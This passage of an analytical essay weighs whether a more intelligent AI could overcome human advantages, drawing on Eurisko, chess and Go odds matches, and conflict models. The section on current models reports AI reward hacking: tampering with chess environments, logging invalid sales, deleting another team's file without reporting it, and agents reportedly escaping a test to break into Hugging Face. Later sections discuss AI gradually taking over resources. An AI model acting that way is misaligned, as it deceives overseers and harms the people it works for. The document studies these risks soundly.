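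A better reasoner can also choose better things to test. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a drug raises the recovery rate from 50% to 55%, a standard trial needs about 1,600 patients in each group. If the drug raises the rate to 70%, about 100 are enough. Researchers who could pick out the more effective drug in advance would need about one-sixteenth as many patients. They might not finish sooner, though, because finding out whether a drug still works after five years takes five years, unless some earlier sign reliably predicts the result. Amodei suggests that AI could find ways around some of these delays, for example by developing laboratory methods that replace animal trials.

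A model can sometimes predict a result without a new experiment. AlphaFold predicted the structures of many proteins this way, but it learned from structures that biologists had spent decades determining.

Many copies of an AI can also make observations at the same time. In the contamination example, the laboratory can number the samples from 0 to 1,023 in binary, which takes ten digits. For each digit, it mixes together some of every sample that has a 1 in that position, then tests the mixture. Writing 1 for a positive result and 0 for a negative one gives the number of the contaminated sample. If each test takes a day, running all ten at once takes one day instead of ten. This works because the laboratory can plan all the tests in advance. When researchers can't design the next experiment until they have seen the last result, extra copies don't shorten the sequence.

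The copies also need different things to observe. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if current trends lasted a decade, effective computing power would grow enough to replace each copy running today with more copies than there are people. But a billion copies reading the same medical records have no more data than one copy. To collect new facts, they would need their own instruments, laboratories or patients. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that AI's interfaces with the world and legal restrictions will matter greatly, but leave both out of their forecast.

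### Who controls access

In Microsoft's simulation, the gatekeeper answered every proper request immediately, and no patient refused a test or went home. Outside a simulation, an AI depends on whoever controls access to patients, laboratories and records. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'. The study will need the cooperation of the hospital and its patients.

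This dependence limits an AI much more if people distrust it than if they find it useful. A hospital that gets better diagnoses from a system has reason to give it more records. A widely used system could see more patients in a day than a doctor sees in a career, and if its owners are allowed to use the data, every copy can benefit from what the others have seen. Learning by doing may start slowly, for the reasons Narayanan gives, but later favour AI. The owners of information also cannot always withhold it, as the many ways around encryption show.

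A shortage of facts is partly another shared limit. Neither humans nor AI know the results of experiments that nobody has done, so the relative-advantage reply applies again, and the diagnosis study is evidence that AI can get more out of each test. But people own the laboratories and hospitals and can refuse an AI's requests, which gives them an advantage that does not depend on reasoning better. To use it, they have to recognise which requests to refuse, and that becomes harder if the AI understands better than they do what it could learn from the answers.

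## When does changing the rules beat solving the game?

A player who cannot win a game under its current rules may be able to win a slightly different one. Changing the game means altering what the players can do, who takes part or who moves first. Restating a problem, as when someone counts the colours on a chessboard, leaves the rules alone. Under Premise 1 of the intractability argument, an agent's tasks are fixed, but changing the game could let an agent avoid a hard search even if the original task has no shortcut.

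### A losing game and three ways out

Suppose Ann and Bob play rock-paper-scissors, but Ann has to show her hand first. The table gives Ann's result, and the last row is a move she would like to add.

| Ann shows | Bob answers rock | Bob answers paper | Bob answers scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | tie | loss | win |
| Paper | win | tie | loss |
| Scissors | loss | win | tie |
| Dynamite | win | win | win |

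Each of the first three rows contains a loss, and Bob will always choose it. Ann can turn this into a certain win in several ways:

- She adds a move, dynamite, that beats everything.
- She reverses the order of play. Every column contains a win for her, so she can wait for Bob's hand and pick the right answer.
- She adds players. Two friends join her, and the side wins if any of its hands beats Bob's. They show one rock, one paper and one scissors, and Bob has no safe reply.

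Ann is no better at the game than before, but someone has to accept the change, whether Bob or a referee.

Finding a change like this can be far easier than finding the best play. An old trick lets a beginner score one point in two games against chess grandmasters. The beginner plays Black against one and White against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. In effect the grandmasters play each other, so the beginner either wins one game and loses one, or draws both. The trick takes no chess skill, and against either grandmaster alone the beginner would expect to score almost nothing. It stops working once the grandmasters notice it and refuse to continue.

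### Changing what a vote is about

The political scientist William Riker thought that much of politics consists of changing the game. In *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986), he called this skill "heresthetic", the art of arranging a decision so that other people end up on the winning side with you, whether or not you have persuaded them.

One method is to control the agenda. Suppose three equal groups of voters choose among a road, a school and a tax cut. The first group ranks them in that order. The second prefers the school, then the tax cut, then the road, and the third prefers the tax cut, then the road, then the school. In pairwise votes, the road beats the school, the school beats the tax cut and the tax cut beats the road, each by two groups to one. Suppose the chair holds one vote between two of the options and a second between the winner and the third. If everyone votes for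 what they prefer, the option that enters last always wins, so a chair who wants the road only has to save it for the second vote.

Another method is to add a new dimension to a dispute. In 1970 the US Army planned to ship nerve gas from Okinawa to the Pacific Northwest. Senators from that region objected, but most others had little reason to care where the gas went. Senator Warren Magnuson of Washington argued that the shipment was part of a deal with Japan on which the President should have consulted the Senate. Enough senators who cared about the Senate's powers but not about the gas joined him to pass a ban.

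Magnuson had to know what his colleagues cared about, and the Senate had to be willing to hear the new argument, but he did not need to win the argument about whether the shipment was safe.

### Adding a competitor

Adam Brandenburger and Barry Nalebuff applied the idea to business in *Co-opetition* (1996). They list five elements of a game that a company can change: the players, the value each player adds, the rules, the tactics that shape what players believe, and the scope, meaning the game's links to other games.

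Their example of changing the players is the market for aspartame, an artificial sweetener that Monsanto sold as NutraSweet. Monsanto's European patent expired in 1987, and the Holland Sweetener Company built a plant to compete. Monsanto responded by cutting its European price from about $70 a pound to between $22 and $30. Holland Sweetener lost money but hoped to win business from Coca-Cola and Pepsi when the American patent expired at the end of 1992. Shortly before then, both companies signed new long-term contracts with Monsanto. They had mainly wanted a lower price for NutraSweet rather than a new supplier, and the presence of a rival got it for them, saving them a combined $200 million or so a year.

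Holland Sweetener's entry changed the game, but its potential customers took most of the gain. Brandenburger and Nalebuff argue that the company should have asked them to pay for its entry in advance, for example through guaranteed orders. It closed in 2006. The case supports the claim that changing the players can be worth more than bargaining skilfully under the old arrangement, but it also shows that whoever makes the change may not profit from it.

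### Marking the floor

Engineers often change a machine's surroundings to make its task easier. Gwern points out that a warehouse robot may be worse than a human worker at driving around, but the owner can put lines or barcodes on the floor so that the robot can always determine its location. Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012, built its robots to work this way.

A robot that estimates its position by counting its wheel turns accumulates errors. If the estimate is off by 1% of the distance travelled, the robot may be 10 metres out after a kilometre. With a marker every metre, it corrects itself before the error exceeds a centimetre, and it no longer has to do the much harder task of recognising its surroundings from camera images.

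Even with the markers, finding the best routes for many robots at once is NP-hard, though a warehouse can manage with one-way aisles and routes that are good but not optimal. The method also requires control of the space, which a company has in its own warehouse but a carmaker, which cannot put barcodes on every street, does not.

### Eurisko's fleets

The best-known case of a computer program winning in this general way dates from 1981. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, had written Eurisko, a program that invented and tested its own rules of thumb. He applied it to Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which each player spends an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. *EURISKO*, Lenat's 1983 paper, describes about 50 parameters per ship with about 10 values for each, which gives roughly 10^50 possible ships. A fleet could have up to 100 ships.

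The game's designers had concluded from a linear programming model that the best fleet was about 20 enormous ships. Lenat started Eurisko with a similar fleet. The program varied the design, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and tried to derive a general rule from the result. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that it simulated some 10,000 battles. Each morning Lenat read the results, deleted rules that looked wrong and rewarded promising ones.

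Eurisko ended up with 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. In a typical tournament battle, the first exchange of fire reduced the opponent's fleet from 20 ships to 15 and Eurisko's from 96 to 81. A few exchanges later, the opponent had none left and Eurisko still had more than 40. Lenat, who had never played the game, won all six rounds of the national tournament in California.

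Many of the program's discoveries were loopholes. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough crew. It also found a tiny ship that ordinary weapons could not hit. In the final, Lenat explained to his opponent that if Eurisko's fleet began to lose, this ship could hold the line while the others withdrew for repairs, after which the battle would start again. He could repeat this until he was winning. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

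The organisers then changed the rules. *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, a draft by Housman (1982), proposed abolishing repairs and giving attackers some chance against "impossible to hit" ships. Johnson reports that the organisers announced the final version only about a week before the 1982 tournament. Lenat said this would have been too little time the year before, but some of Eurisko's general rules still applied. One was that the best design was usually just short of extreme. The program produced a fleet of fast ships with no armour and won again. Lenat withdrew after the organisers told him they would end the tournaments if Eurisko entered and won in 1983.

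Eurisko won by taking the written rules literally, while most entrants assumed the game would resemble a real naval battle. Only the organisers changed the rules. Humans could find loopholes too. Housman complained that players were using robot pilots to get around a limit on pilots, and installing single weapons just to absorb damage. Lenat notes that a less extreme version of Eurisko's fleet came second in 1981. *Note to Self* (2025), a wargamer's blog post, adds that two other national tournaments that year had different winners, with no play-off between them.

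Eurisko's share of the credit for the victory is also uncertain. Lenat gave himself 60% and Eurisko 40%, and wrote that neither could have won alone. One view in a forum discussion, *Replicating Douglas Lenat’s Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, is that even 40% was generous, and that Lenat won by using Eurisko for calculations that would have been tedious by hand. Either way, a newcomer with a computer beat experienced players twice without anything close to an exhaustive search.

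Eurisko also exploited Lenat's scoring system. The program rated each of its rules of thumb by how useful it had been, and one new rule quickly reached nearly the highest possible rating. Lenat found that this rule did nothing except add its name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule produced something valuable. He eventually had to put part of the code where the program could not modify it.

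### Cheating by current models

Researchers now call this behaviour reward hacking or specification gaming. The system scores well by doing something its designers did not intend. In 2025 Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues asked language models to win at chess against a strong engine. Some reasoning models, when they were losing, tampered with the game's computer environment instead of looking for better moves.

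That was a single artificial setting, but Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested models in eight settings in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. In one, a model records sales on the last day of the quarter. It has too few valid sales to meet its quota, but its emails offer chances to log invalid ones, such as a colleague's sale. Every model tested cheated at least sometimes in most of the settings. The researchers also compared four pairs of models before and after training that rewards successful reasoning, and found that the training increased cheating by 32% to 170%. Telling a model not to exploit a particular weakness reduced cheating but did not eliminate it.

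Newer models differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared with other teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

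These rates measure how often a model takes a forbidden shortcut, not how well it can find one. GPT-6.2 Astra is among the most capable models and cheats least, so a low rate doesn't show that a model lacks the ability. The shortcuts were also easy to reach in the scenarios the testers built, so taking them often doesn't demonstrate strategic skill.

The tests are even weaker evidence about power in the world. When a model alters a chess file during a test, the researchers can discard the false result. An agent that changed the rules would gain lasting power only if other people kept accepting the outcome or could not reverse it. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. That is plausible as a point about a model's reliability, but it doesn't show whether the cheating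 would succeed in those settings.

Some evidence comes from outside the tests. According to InternetUA, in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Their only aim was a better score. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, 3.4% of which an automated classifier rated as severe. Nobody has verified the complaints. Most concern agents that did too much or damaged something, and only 6% were classed as reward hacking.

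### Who enforces the rules?

Skeptics can point out that whoever already holds power usually enforces the rules. Eurisko's run ended because the organisers owned the tournament and could threaten to close it, not because anyone outplayed it. The same applies to a warehouse, where the owner decides what goes on the floor, and to much of computing. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that defenders have the advantage in cyber conflict, including that they determine the "digital terrain" on which attackers must operate.

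This is a good reply wherever one body controls entry, can see what the players are doing and is willing to exclude them. People currently run the courts, the companies and the data centres, so they start out as the enforcers. But the organisers' first attempt failed, even though they had seen Eurisko's fleet and rewritten the rules in response. They succeeded only by threatening to abolish the event, and a government can't close a market or an election so easily. Lohn also lists nine arguments in attackers' favour, including that they choose whom to strike, when and why. An enforcer who has to anticipate every loophole has the harder task, because an opponent needs to find only one.

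Enforcement is also weaker against changes that break no rule. Magnuson, for example, persuaded the Senate to see a vote differently, and no official had grounds to stop him.

### Rivals can change the game too

Riker also describes a rule change that failed. In AD 105 the Roman Senate had to decide what to do with the freedmen of the consul Afranius Dexter, who had died in suspicious circumstances. Some senators wanted to acquit them, some to banish them and some to execute them. Pliny the Younger favoured acquittal, which had more support than either punishment but less than the two combined.

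Suppose that 45 of 100 senators wanted acquittal, 35 banishment and 20 execution. If the Senate first chose between acquittal and punishment, acquittal would lose 55 to 45. Pliny therefore argued for a single three-way vote, which acquittal would win with 45. He got the three-way vote, but the leader of the group that wanted execution then switched to banishment, which apparently won. With these numbers, acquittal would again have lost 55 to 45.

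Pliny's opponents could see what he was doing, so they did not need to be as inventive as he was. A change that is easy to find is often easy to answer or copy. Bob can demand dynamite too, and then he and Ann tie. AI agents readily copy one another's tricks. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

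So a single change may bring only a brief advantage, as with a published reformulation. But the other side's ability to respond does not restore the original game, in which both sides were stuck with the same hard problem. If both can alter the rules, the outcome depends partly on who finds better changes and who answers them sooner, which the theorems about the original game don't address. The theorems also don't show that the more intelligent side will win. Pliny's opponents, for example, had the votes and needed only one simple countermove.

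### The attempts nobody remembers

Books about strategy are full of people who won by changing the game, partly because failures make less interesting stories. Suppose 1,000 people try changing the game and 2% succeed. If writers record all 20 successes but only 1% of the 980 failures, readers will see 20 successes and about 10 failures, and conclude that it works two-thirds of the time.

This objection seriously weakens any estimate of how often such changes work. Riker, Brandenburger and Nalebuff chose cases that illustrated their ideas, and their books give no success rate. Gray Swan counts every run, but it counts cheating, which is not the same as gaining a lasting advantage.

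Lenat's paper also reports where Eurisko disappointed him. In elementary mathematics, it rediscovered many known results but found no powerful new rules of thumb specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suspected that great mathematicians had left little there for simple methods to find, though he also blamed the way he had organised the program's knowledge. The fleet game, by contrast, had long, complicated rules, and 1981 was its first year of tournaments. Loopholes are probably most common in rules like these, which few people have had time to test.

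A low success rate matters less to an agent that can make many attempts, just as a beneficial mutation that usually dies out will probably survive if it appears often enough. Eurisko could lose thousands of simulated battles and use up only computing time. But a politician who tries to change a voting procedure, or a company that builds a factory to enter a market, may get only one attempt. An AI caught tampering with a real institution may lose access to it.

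## How large a head start can superior skill overcome?

A player who finds better moves or loopholes than an opponent can still lose if the opponent starts far enough ahead. In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel uses this point to argue against fears of AI takeover. People already own almost everything, so an AI might do far better than people within the same limits and still lose to them. Hoel's argument can therefore succeed even if the relative-advantage reply is right.

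### Hoel's no-win scenarios

For the sake of argument, Hoel assumes an AI 100 times smarter than a human at every kind of problem people solve. At chess, the best human players could hope for a draw at most. But if the AI started with only its king and pawns, Hoel, who is not a practised player, expects to win easily by trading pieces until nothing is left to defend the king. In the video game StarCraft, players gather resources, build an army and fight. Hoel thinks that starting the AI 30 seconds late would probably let great human players win consistently, and that changing the starting resources could make it lose even to a mediocre player.

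Hoel argues that we overrate intelligence because we judge it in contests where everything else is equal. Hoel's last example is an imaginary game called Conquer the World, in which a lone agent has to defeat every nation without dying. Hoel compares this to a StarCraft match in which the AI starts with a single drone, human bases cover the whole map, and the AI loses whatever the drone does.

Everyone agrees that some head starts are too large to overcome, but the examples don't show how large. Hoel gives no results from real games, though chess and Go players have produced many.

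### Chess without a knight, a rook or a queen

Chess players call a material handicap "odds". The developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, run programs on the website Lichess that give odds to anyone who wants to play. Mcgowan explains in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that they train these programs by having a Leela network play a piece down against another network that imitates human play, so that it learns to look for moves that people are likely to miss.

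The special training made a large difference. In three matches at knight odds against grandmasters, the engine Komodo Dragon had won 3 games, drawn 8 and lost 10. Marcogio9 (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, reports that the new Leela network won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 at the same odds against grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes a side plus 10 seconds a move. The Lenderman match was unofficial, and the two engines faced different opponents.

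The most careful test took place in November 2025, when 19 players competed for prize money at classical speed at a club in Jerusalem. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) gives the results, along with figures for blitz (very fast) games against grandmasters in the world's top 50. Guier quotes the result of a knight-odds match against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest players in the world (*Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, 2025). In March 2026 the Leela Chess Zero project offered $300 to the first strong player to beat a version that gives up its queen in return for a knight (*Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess*, 2026).

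| What Leela gave up | Time for the human | Opponents | Leela's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Nakamura | 14 of 16 |
| Knight | 15 minutes + 10 seconds a move | Lenderman | 15 of 18 |
| Rook | mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Top-50 grandmasters (average rating 2714) | 44.5 of 59 |
| Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | Jerusalem players (average rating 2166) | 22 of 31 |
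| Queen for a knight | mostly 3 minutes + 1 second a move | Jeffery Xiong (blitz rating over 2700) | 14 of 34 |

Nakamura did better than other top-50 players, who had scored 4% in 80 games at knight odds without a win. The larger handicap helped him less than he expected. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura also lost a blitz match at rook odds, 9.5 to 4.5, though he drew a match of even faster games at queen odds. Xiong was the only player to win the queen-for-knight prize. Several other grandmasters tried, but none came close to an even score.

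Time to think mattered more than which piece was missing. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that at rook odds humans play about 600 rating points better with 90 minutes than with three. At classical speed, it estimates that a fair opponent for Leela would be rated about 2600 if Leela plays without a knight and 2400 if it plays without a rook, a difference of only 200. Grandmaster Awonder Liang's knight-odds match points the same way. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that Liang lost six and drew four of ten games at three minutes plus two seconds a move, but won one and drew three of the match's other four games.

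Even with 90 minutes, people found it hard to keep their lead. Nobody in Jerusalem won at rook odds with less than 97% accuracy by Lichess's measure, and some players lost with over 90%. Leela kept the position complicated and gradually reduced its deficit until the human made one serious mistake. It played at blitz speed, with up to 12 games at once on a home computer.

### What skill was worth in material

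Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) values a queen at 9 points, a rook at 4.6, a pair of bishops at 7 and a knight at 3. If each pawn counts as 1, a full army is worth 39.2 points. Leela has 88% as much material as its opponent when it starts without a rook, and 83% when it starts without its queen and its opponent starts without a knight. In blitz, superhuman skill more than made up for the 12% deficit against the world's best players, but the 17% deficit was slightly too much against one of them. With an hour and a half to think, a strong grandmaster can hold his own when Leela is missing only a knight, an 8% deficit.

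These percentages are rough. The later Jerusalem post argues that the usual piece values suit endgames, and that a rook is worth only about a third more than a knight at the start of a game.

Weaker players can also win if they get a bigger head start. In the comments on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, someone who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess describes beating Leela, after several attempts, when it started without its bishops and knights, about a third of its material. The player traded pieces whenever possible, because once Leela had only two or three left, a person could check each of its possible replies.

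Hoel is right about the game with only a king and eight pawns. Those pieces are worth about 20% of a full army, a far greater handicap than any that Leela has overcome against a competent player. But Leela's results also show that Hoel underestimates what skill can do against smaller leads. Until recently, most chess players would have thought an extra rook was enough for any master to beat any opponent.

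### Two stones in Go

In handicap Go, the weaker player gets a head start of extra stones on the board. In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, took a two-stone handicap against KataGo, the leading open-source program. He lost the first game and won the next two. According to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), he began the deciding game 18.5 points ahead and won by 11.5, so KataGo recovered only seven points.

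The conditions helped Shin. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that he had five hours for each game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. In an interview in game designer Frank Lantz's *Go Lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse says he believes the organisers also turned down the settings KataGo uses to press a weaker opponent. Morse says another program, FineArt, wins about 90% of its casual online games against professionals at the same handicap when the humans have a minute a move.

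Shin protected his lead by making the games simpler. In the second, he played a long memorised opening sequence that filled a corner and left KataGo less room to complicate the game. He won the third by avoiding fights, as Seoul Shinmun's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) reports. Lantz describes this as giving up part of an advantage to simplify the game. The chess novice who kept trading pieces did much the same.

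Morse thinks KataGo is within one stone, or about 14 points, of perfect play. If so, programs have little room left to improve in ordinary Go. But a program could still learn to give larger handicaps by studying human mistakes, as Leela did.

### The gambler's ruin

A chess player who starts without a rook has one game in which to recover, but an agent in the world may have thousands of small opportunities to add to what it has. The standard mathematical model for this is gambler's ruin. Two gamblers have N chips between them and bet one chip at a time until one of them has everything. One gambler starts with i chips, wins each bet with probability p and loses it with probability q = 1 − p.

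Let P(i) be the chance that this gambler ends up with all the chips. After one bet the gambler has either i + 1 chips or i − 1, so

P(i) = p × P(i + 1) + q × P(i − 1)

It follows that each additional chip raises the chance of winning everything by q/p times as much as the previous chip did. The chance is 0 with no chips and 1 with all of them. Adding up the steps gives

P(i) = (1 − (q/p)^i) / (1 − (q/p)^N)

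If the bets are even, the formula becomes i/N, so a gambler with 10 of 200 chips wins everything 5% of the time. If the gambler wins 51% of bets, q/p is about 0.961, and the chance rises to 0.330 / 0.9997, or 33%. The table also shows the chances when the gamblers bet ten chips at a time.

| Chance of winning each bet | Wins everything, one-chip bets | Wins everything, ten-chip bets |
|---|---|---|
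| 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 51% | 33% | 7% |
| 55% | 87% | 19% |

If the gambler bets one chip at a time with a 55% chance of winning each bet, the opponent's wealth hardly matters. Even against someone with unlimited chips, the gambler would have an 87% chance of never going broke. The danger comes almost entirely from an early run of losses, so the outcome depends mainly on how many bets the gambler can lose before going broke. Hoel's point that humanity starts with nearly everything therefore matters little in this model.

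The model leaves out most of what makes a head start useful. In the model, the gambler's chance of winning a bet is the same with one chip as with 199, whereas rich people can usually hire better advisers, wait for better terms and survive mistakes. The bets are also small and independent, and the opponent keeps playing. In practice, a rich opponent who notices the losses can leave the table or insist on larger stakes. Moving to ten-chip bets cuts the better gambler's overall chance of winning from 87% to 19%.

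The opponent would also have time to notice. With a 51% chance of winning each bet, a gambler who eventually wins everything needs about 7,500 bets on average. That takes more than 20 years at one bet a day, but only about five days at one a minute.

### Lanchester's square law

In a battle, unlike in the gambler's ruin, the side with more resources wins more of the exchanges. The English engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out the consequences in *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916). Suppose force A has A units, each of which destroys a enemies an hour, and force B has B units, each of which destroys b. Their numbers then fall at these rates:

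dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

Multiplying the first equation by aA and the second by bB makes the right-hand sides equal, so aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle, and the side with the larger term wins. A force's strength is therefore its quality per unit times the square of its numbers. A force of 100 that faces 300 needs units nine times as effective to fight to a draw. If the units are equally good, the 300 destroy the 100 and lose about 17 of their own. Even if the smaller force's units are four times as effective, the larger side wins with about 224 units left.

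Numbers count twice because the larger force fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. An agent with 5% of the world's forces would be outnumbered 19 to 1, so its units would need to be 361 times as effective as the enemy's to fight evenly. This is the best mathematical support for Hoel's picture of a drone against a map full of bases.

The law gives less support to the example of a 30-second delay in StarCraft. If a player's economy doubled every two minutes early in the game, a human who started 30 seconds sooner would stay about 19% ahead. To make up for an army 19% larger, the AI's units would have to be about 41% more effective. That is a serious handicap, but a much better player might overcome it by controlling its units better, unless the human attacked before the AI had built any defences.

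The square law applies to battles in which every unit can aim at any enemy and switch to a new target as soon as it destroys one. In a narrow pass, only a few soldiers on each side can reach each other, so strength grows in proportion to numbers, and a force outnumbered three to one needs only three times the quality. Three times the quality is also enough if the larger force is split into three equal groups and the smaller force can fight them one at a time. A better planner can therefore reduce the required advantage in quality from ninefold to threefold by choosing when and where to fight.

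Real battles don't always follow the law closely. In 1954 J. H. Engel found that it matched American casualties on Iwo Jima well. But in a 2004 study, Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes fitted several versions to daily records from Kursk and the Ardennes, and none of the basic ones fitted particularly well. So the exact figure of nine is not very reliable, though a large advantage in numbers is clearly hard to overcome in open fighting.

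### Weak players who beat KataGo

Even without a head start, people might also beat a more skilful AI by finding a weakness in it, as Kellin Pelrine did with the encircling trick in Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) describe in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* how they found the trick by training a program solely to beat KataGo. The program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use the copy's neural network to predict its replies.

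The resulting attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it was trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, and KataGo did not respond to the threat to the ring until it was too late. The attacker otherwise played terribly and lost to human amateurs. Searching longer helped KataGo only a little, since the attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions for each move.

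In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to fix this. Each defence stopped the original attack or nearly did, so they trained new attackers against the defended programs. The table shows the results when the defenders examined 65,536 positions per move.

| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| KataGo practises from positions typical of the attack | 56% |
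| KataGo and the attacker train against each other for nine rounds | 42% |
| A different type of neural network replaces KataGo's | 78% |

All three attackers used variations on the ring, which human beginners can learn to recognise. The defences made attacks harder. One new attacker beat the program from the nine-round defence in 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions a move, but in only 4% when the program examined 4,096. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. According to Morse, further training had fixed the most obvious weaknesses by August 2026. Morse expects there are many others that are harder for people to understand, and says that Shin's victories had nothing to do with such weaknesses.

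This is real evidence for the skeptics. An AI can be far better than humans on average and still lose repeatedly to a weak opponent who knows the right trick. People who own an AI can also practise against copies of it as often as they like, as these researchers did. But the attackers had a great advantage because KataGo could not learn from its defeats during the tests. An AI that noticed it was losing could change its play or stop people from getting a copy.

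### Gaining resources without a fight

In the contest Conquer the World, everyone opposes the AI from the start. A reader of The Intrinsic Perspective objected that humanity might instead "simply hand over the keys." People who find that an AI makes better decisions would let it make more of them, until they depended on it as much as they now depend on electricity. If the AI had aims of its own, people would be the ones in the no-win position. Another reader thought an AI would have little reason to try any of this, since it could secure a comfortable niche with far less risk, but that reply addresses the AI's motives rather than its abilities.

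Trade supports the first reader's scenario better than the gambler's ruin does. A customer who pays an AI for a useful service gains from the exchange and has a reason to come back, whereas a gambler's opponent loses whatever the gambler wins and has good reason to stop. The AI can start with very little and never has to win the kind of battle that Lanchester described. Hoel's assumption of a lone agent also fits software poorly, because an AI that earns money could pay to run more copies of itself.

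A skeptic can answer that gradual growth gives people time to respond. If AI systems controlled 0.1% of the world's resources and their holdings grew 20% a year faster than everyone else's, they would need about 38 years to reach half. In that time, governments could limit what AI systems may own, companies could take back decisions they had delegated to AI, and researchers could look for weaknesses in the systems, as they did with KataGo. The chess results support this answer, because people with more time to think defended their lead much better.

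The answer is weaker if growth is fast. If the AI systems' holdings doubled each year relative to everyone else's, they would reach half of the total in about ten years. They would still have only 3% after five years, which might not look alarming, and 11% after seven. People who waited until the share was 11% to act would have about three years before it reached half.

People also have to be willing to use the time. Shin knew from the first move that KataGo was trying to take his lead, and he deliberately gave up some points to keep the rest. A company that hands its purchasing to an AI, by contrast, sees only lower costs. It could easily reverse the decision in the first year, but may find that much harder ten years later, when the employees who used to do the work have left.

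## Does unpredictability erase the advantage of a better planner?

Extra intelligence may not help a planner much if nobody can predict how events will unfold. This version of the skeptics' case does not depend on NP-hardness. It bears on premise 4 of the intractability argument, because a planner gains nothing from thinking much further ahead than its rivals if the future it predicted never happens.

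### How errors grow

Chaotic systems amplify small errors exponentially. Suppose a weather forecast starts with an error of size e and the error doubles every two days. After t days it has grown to e × 2^(t/2). If the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches size E, it lasts

T = 2 log₂(E / e) days

If forecast errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times finer extend the forecast by 2 log₂ 1,000, or about 20 days, and measurements a million times finer extend it by about 40. In brute-force search, too, multiplying the effort by a given factor adds only a fixed amount to the result.

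Real weather has a tighter limit, because errors in small swirls of air double faster than errors in large ones. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz pointed out in 1969 that each improvement in detail therefore extends the forecast by less than the last. If halving the distance between weather stations adds one day to the forecast, and each further halving adds 0.63 times as much as the one before (roughly the ratio that the theory of turbulence gives), then halving the distance forever would add only 2.7 days in total. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues put the limit for predicting day-to-day weather outside the tropics at about two weeks, and estimated that cutting starting errors to a tenth of today's size would extend forecasts by up to five days.

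Heninger and Johnson (2023) apply the limits that chaos puts on prediction to AI in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, which introduces their work on chaos for the research group AI Impacts. They note that after about ten days, large simulations of the atmosphere predict the weather worse than a guess based on the local historical climate. Better instruments can't remove the problem entirely, because quantum mechanics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms. In pinball, for example, if each bounce multiplies the error in the ball's position by five, an error the width of an atom grows to the width of the ball in about 12 bounces.

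Heninger and Johnson are interested in tasks that leave little room for improvement because even the best possible performance is poor, rather than because people already perform perfectly, as in tic-tac-toe. They accept that a superintelligence could often predict the statistics of a chaotic system, just as climate scientists can predict that July will be warmer than January without knowing the weather on any particular day. In some systems, though, the statistics themselves change unpredictably.

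A reader replied that a machine able to imitate ten trillion unusually smart people, each running at 100 times human speed, would be far more capable than humans without being omniscient. Chaos limits particular predictions, so the skeptics also have to show that important contests depend on those predictions.

### Barak and Edelman on long-range strategy

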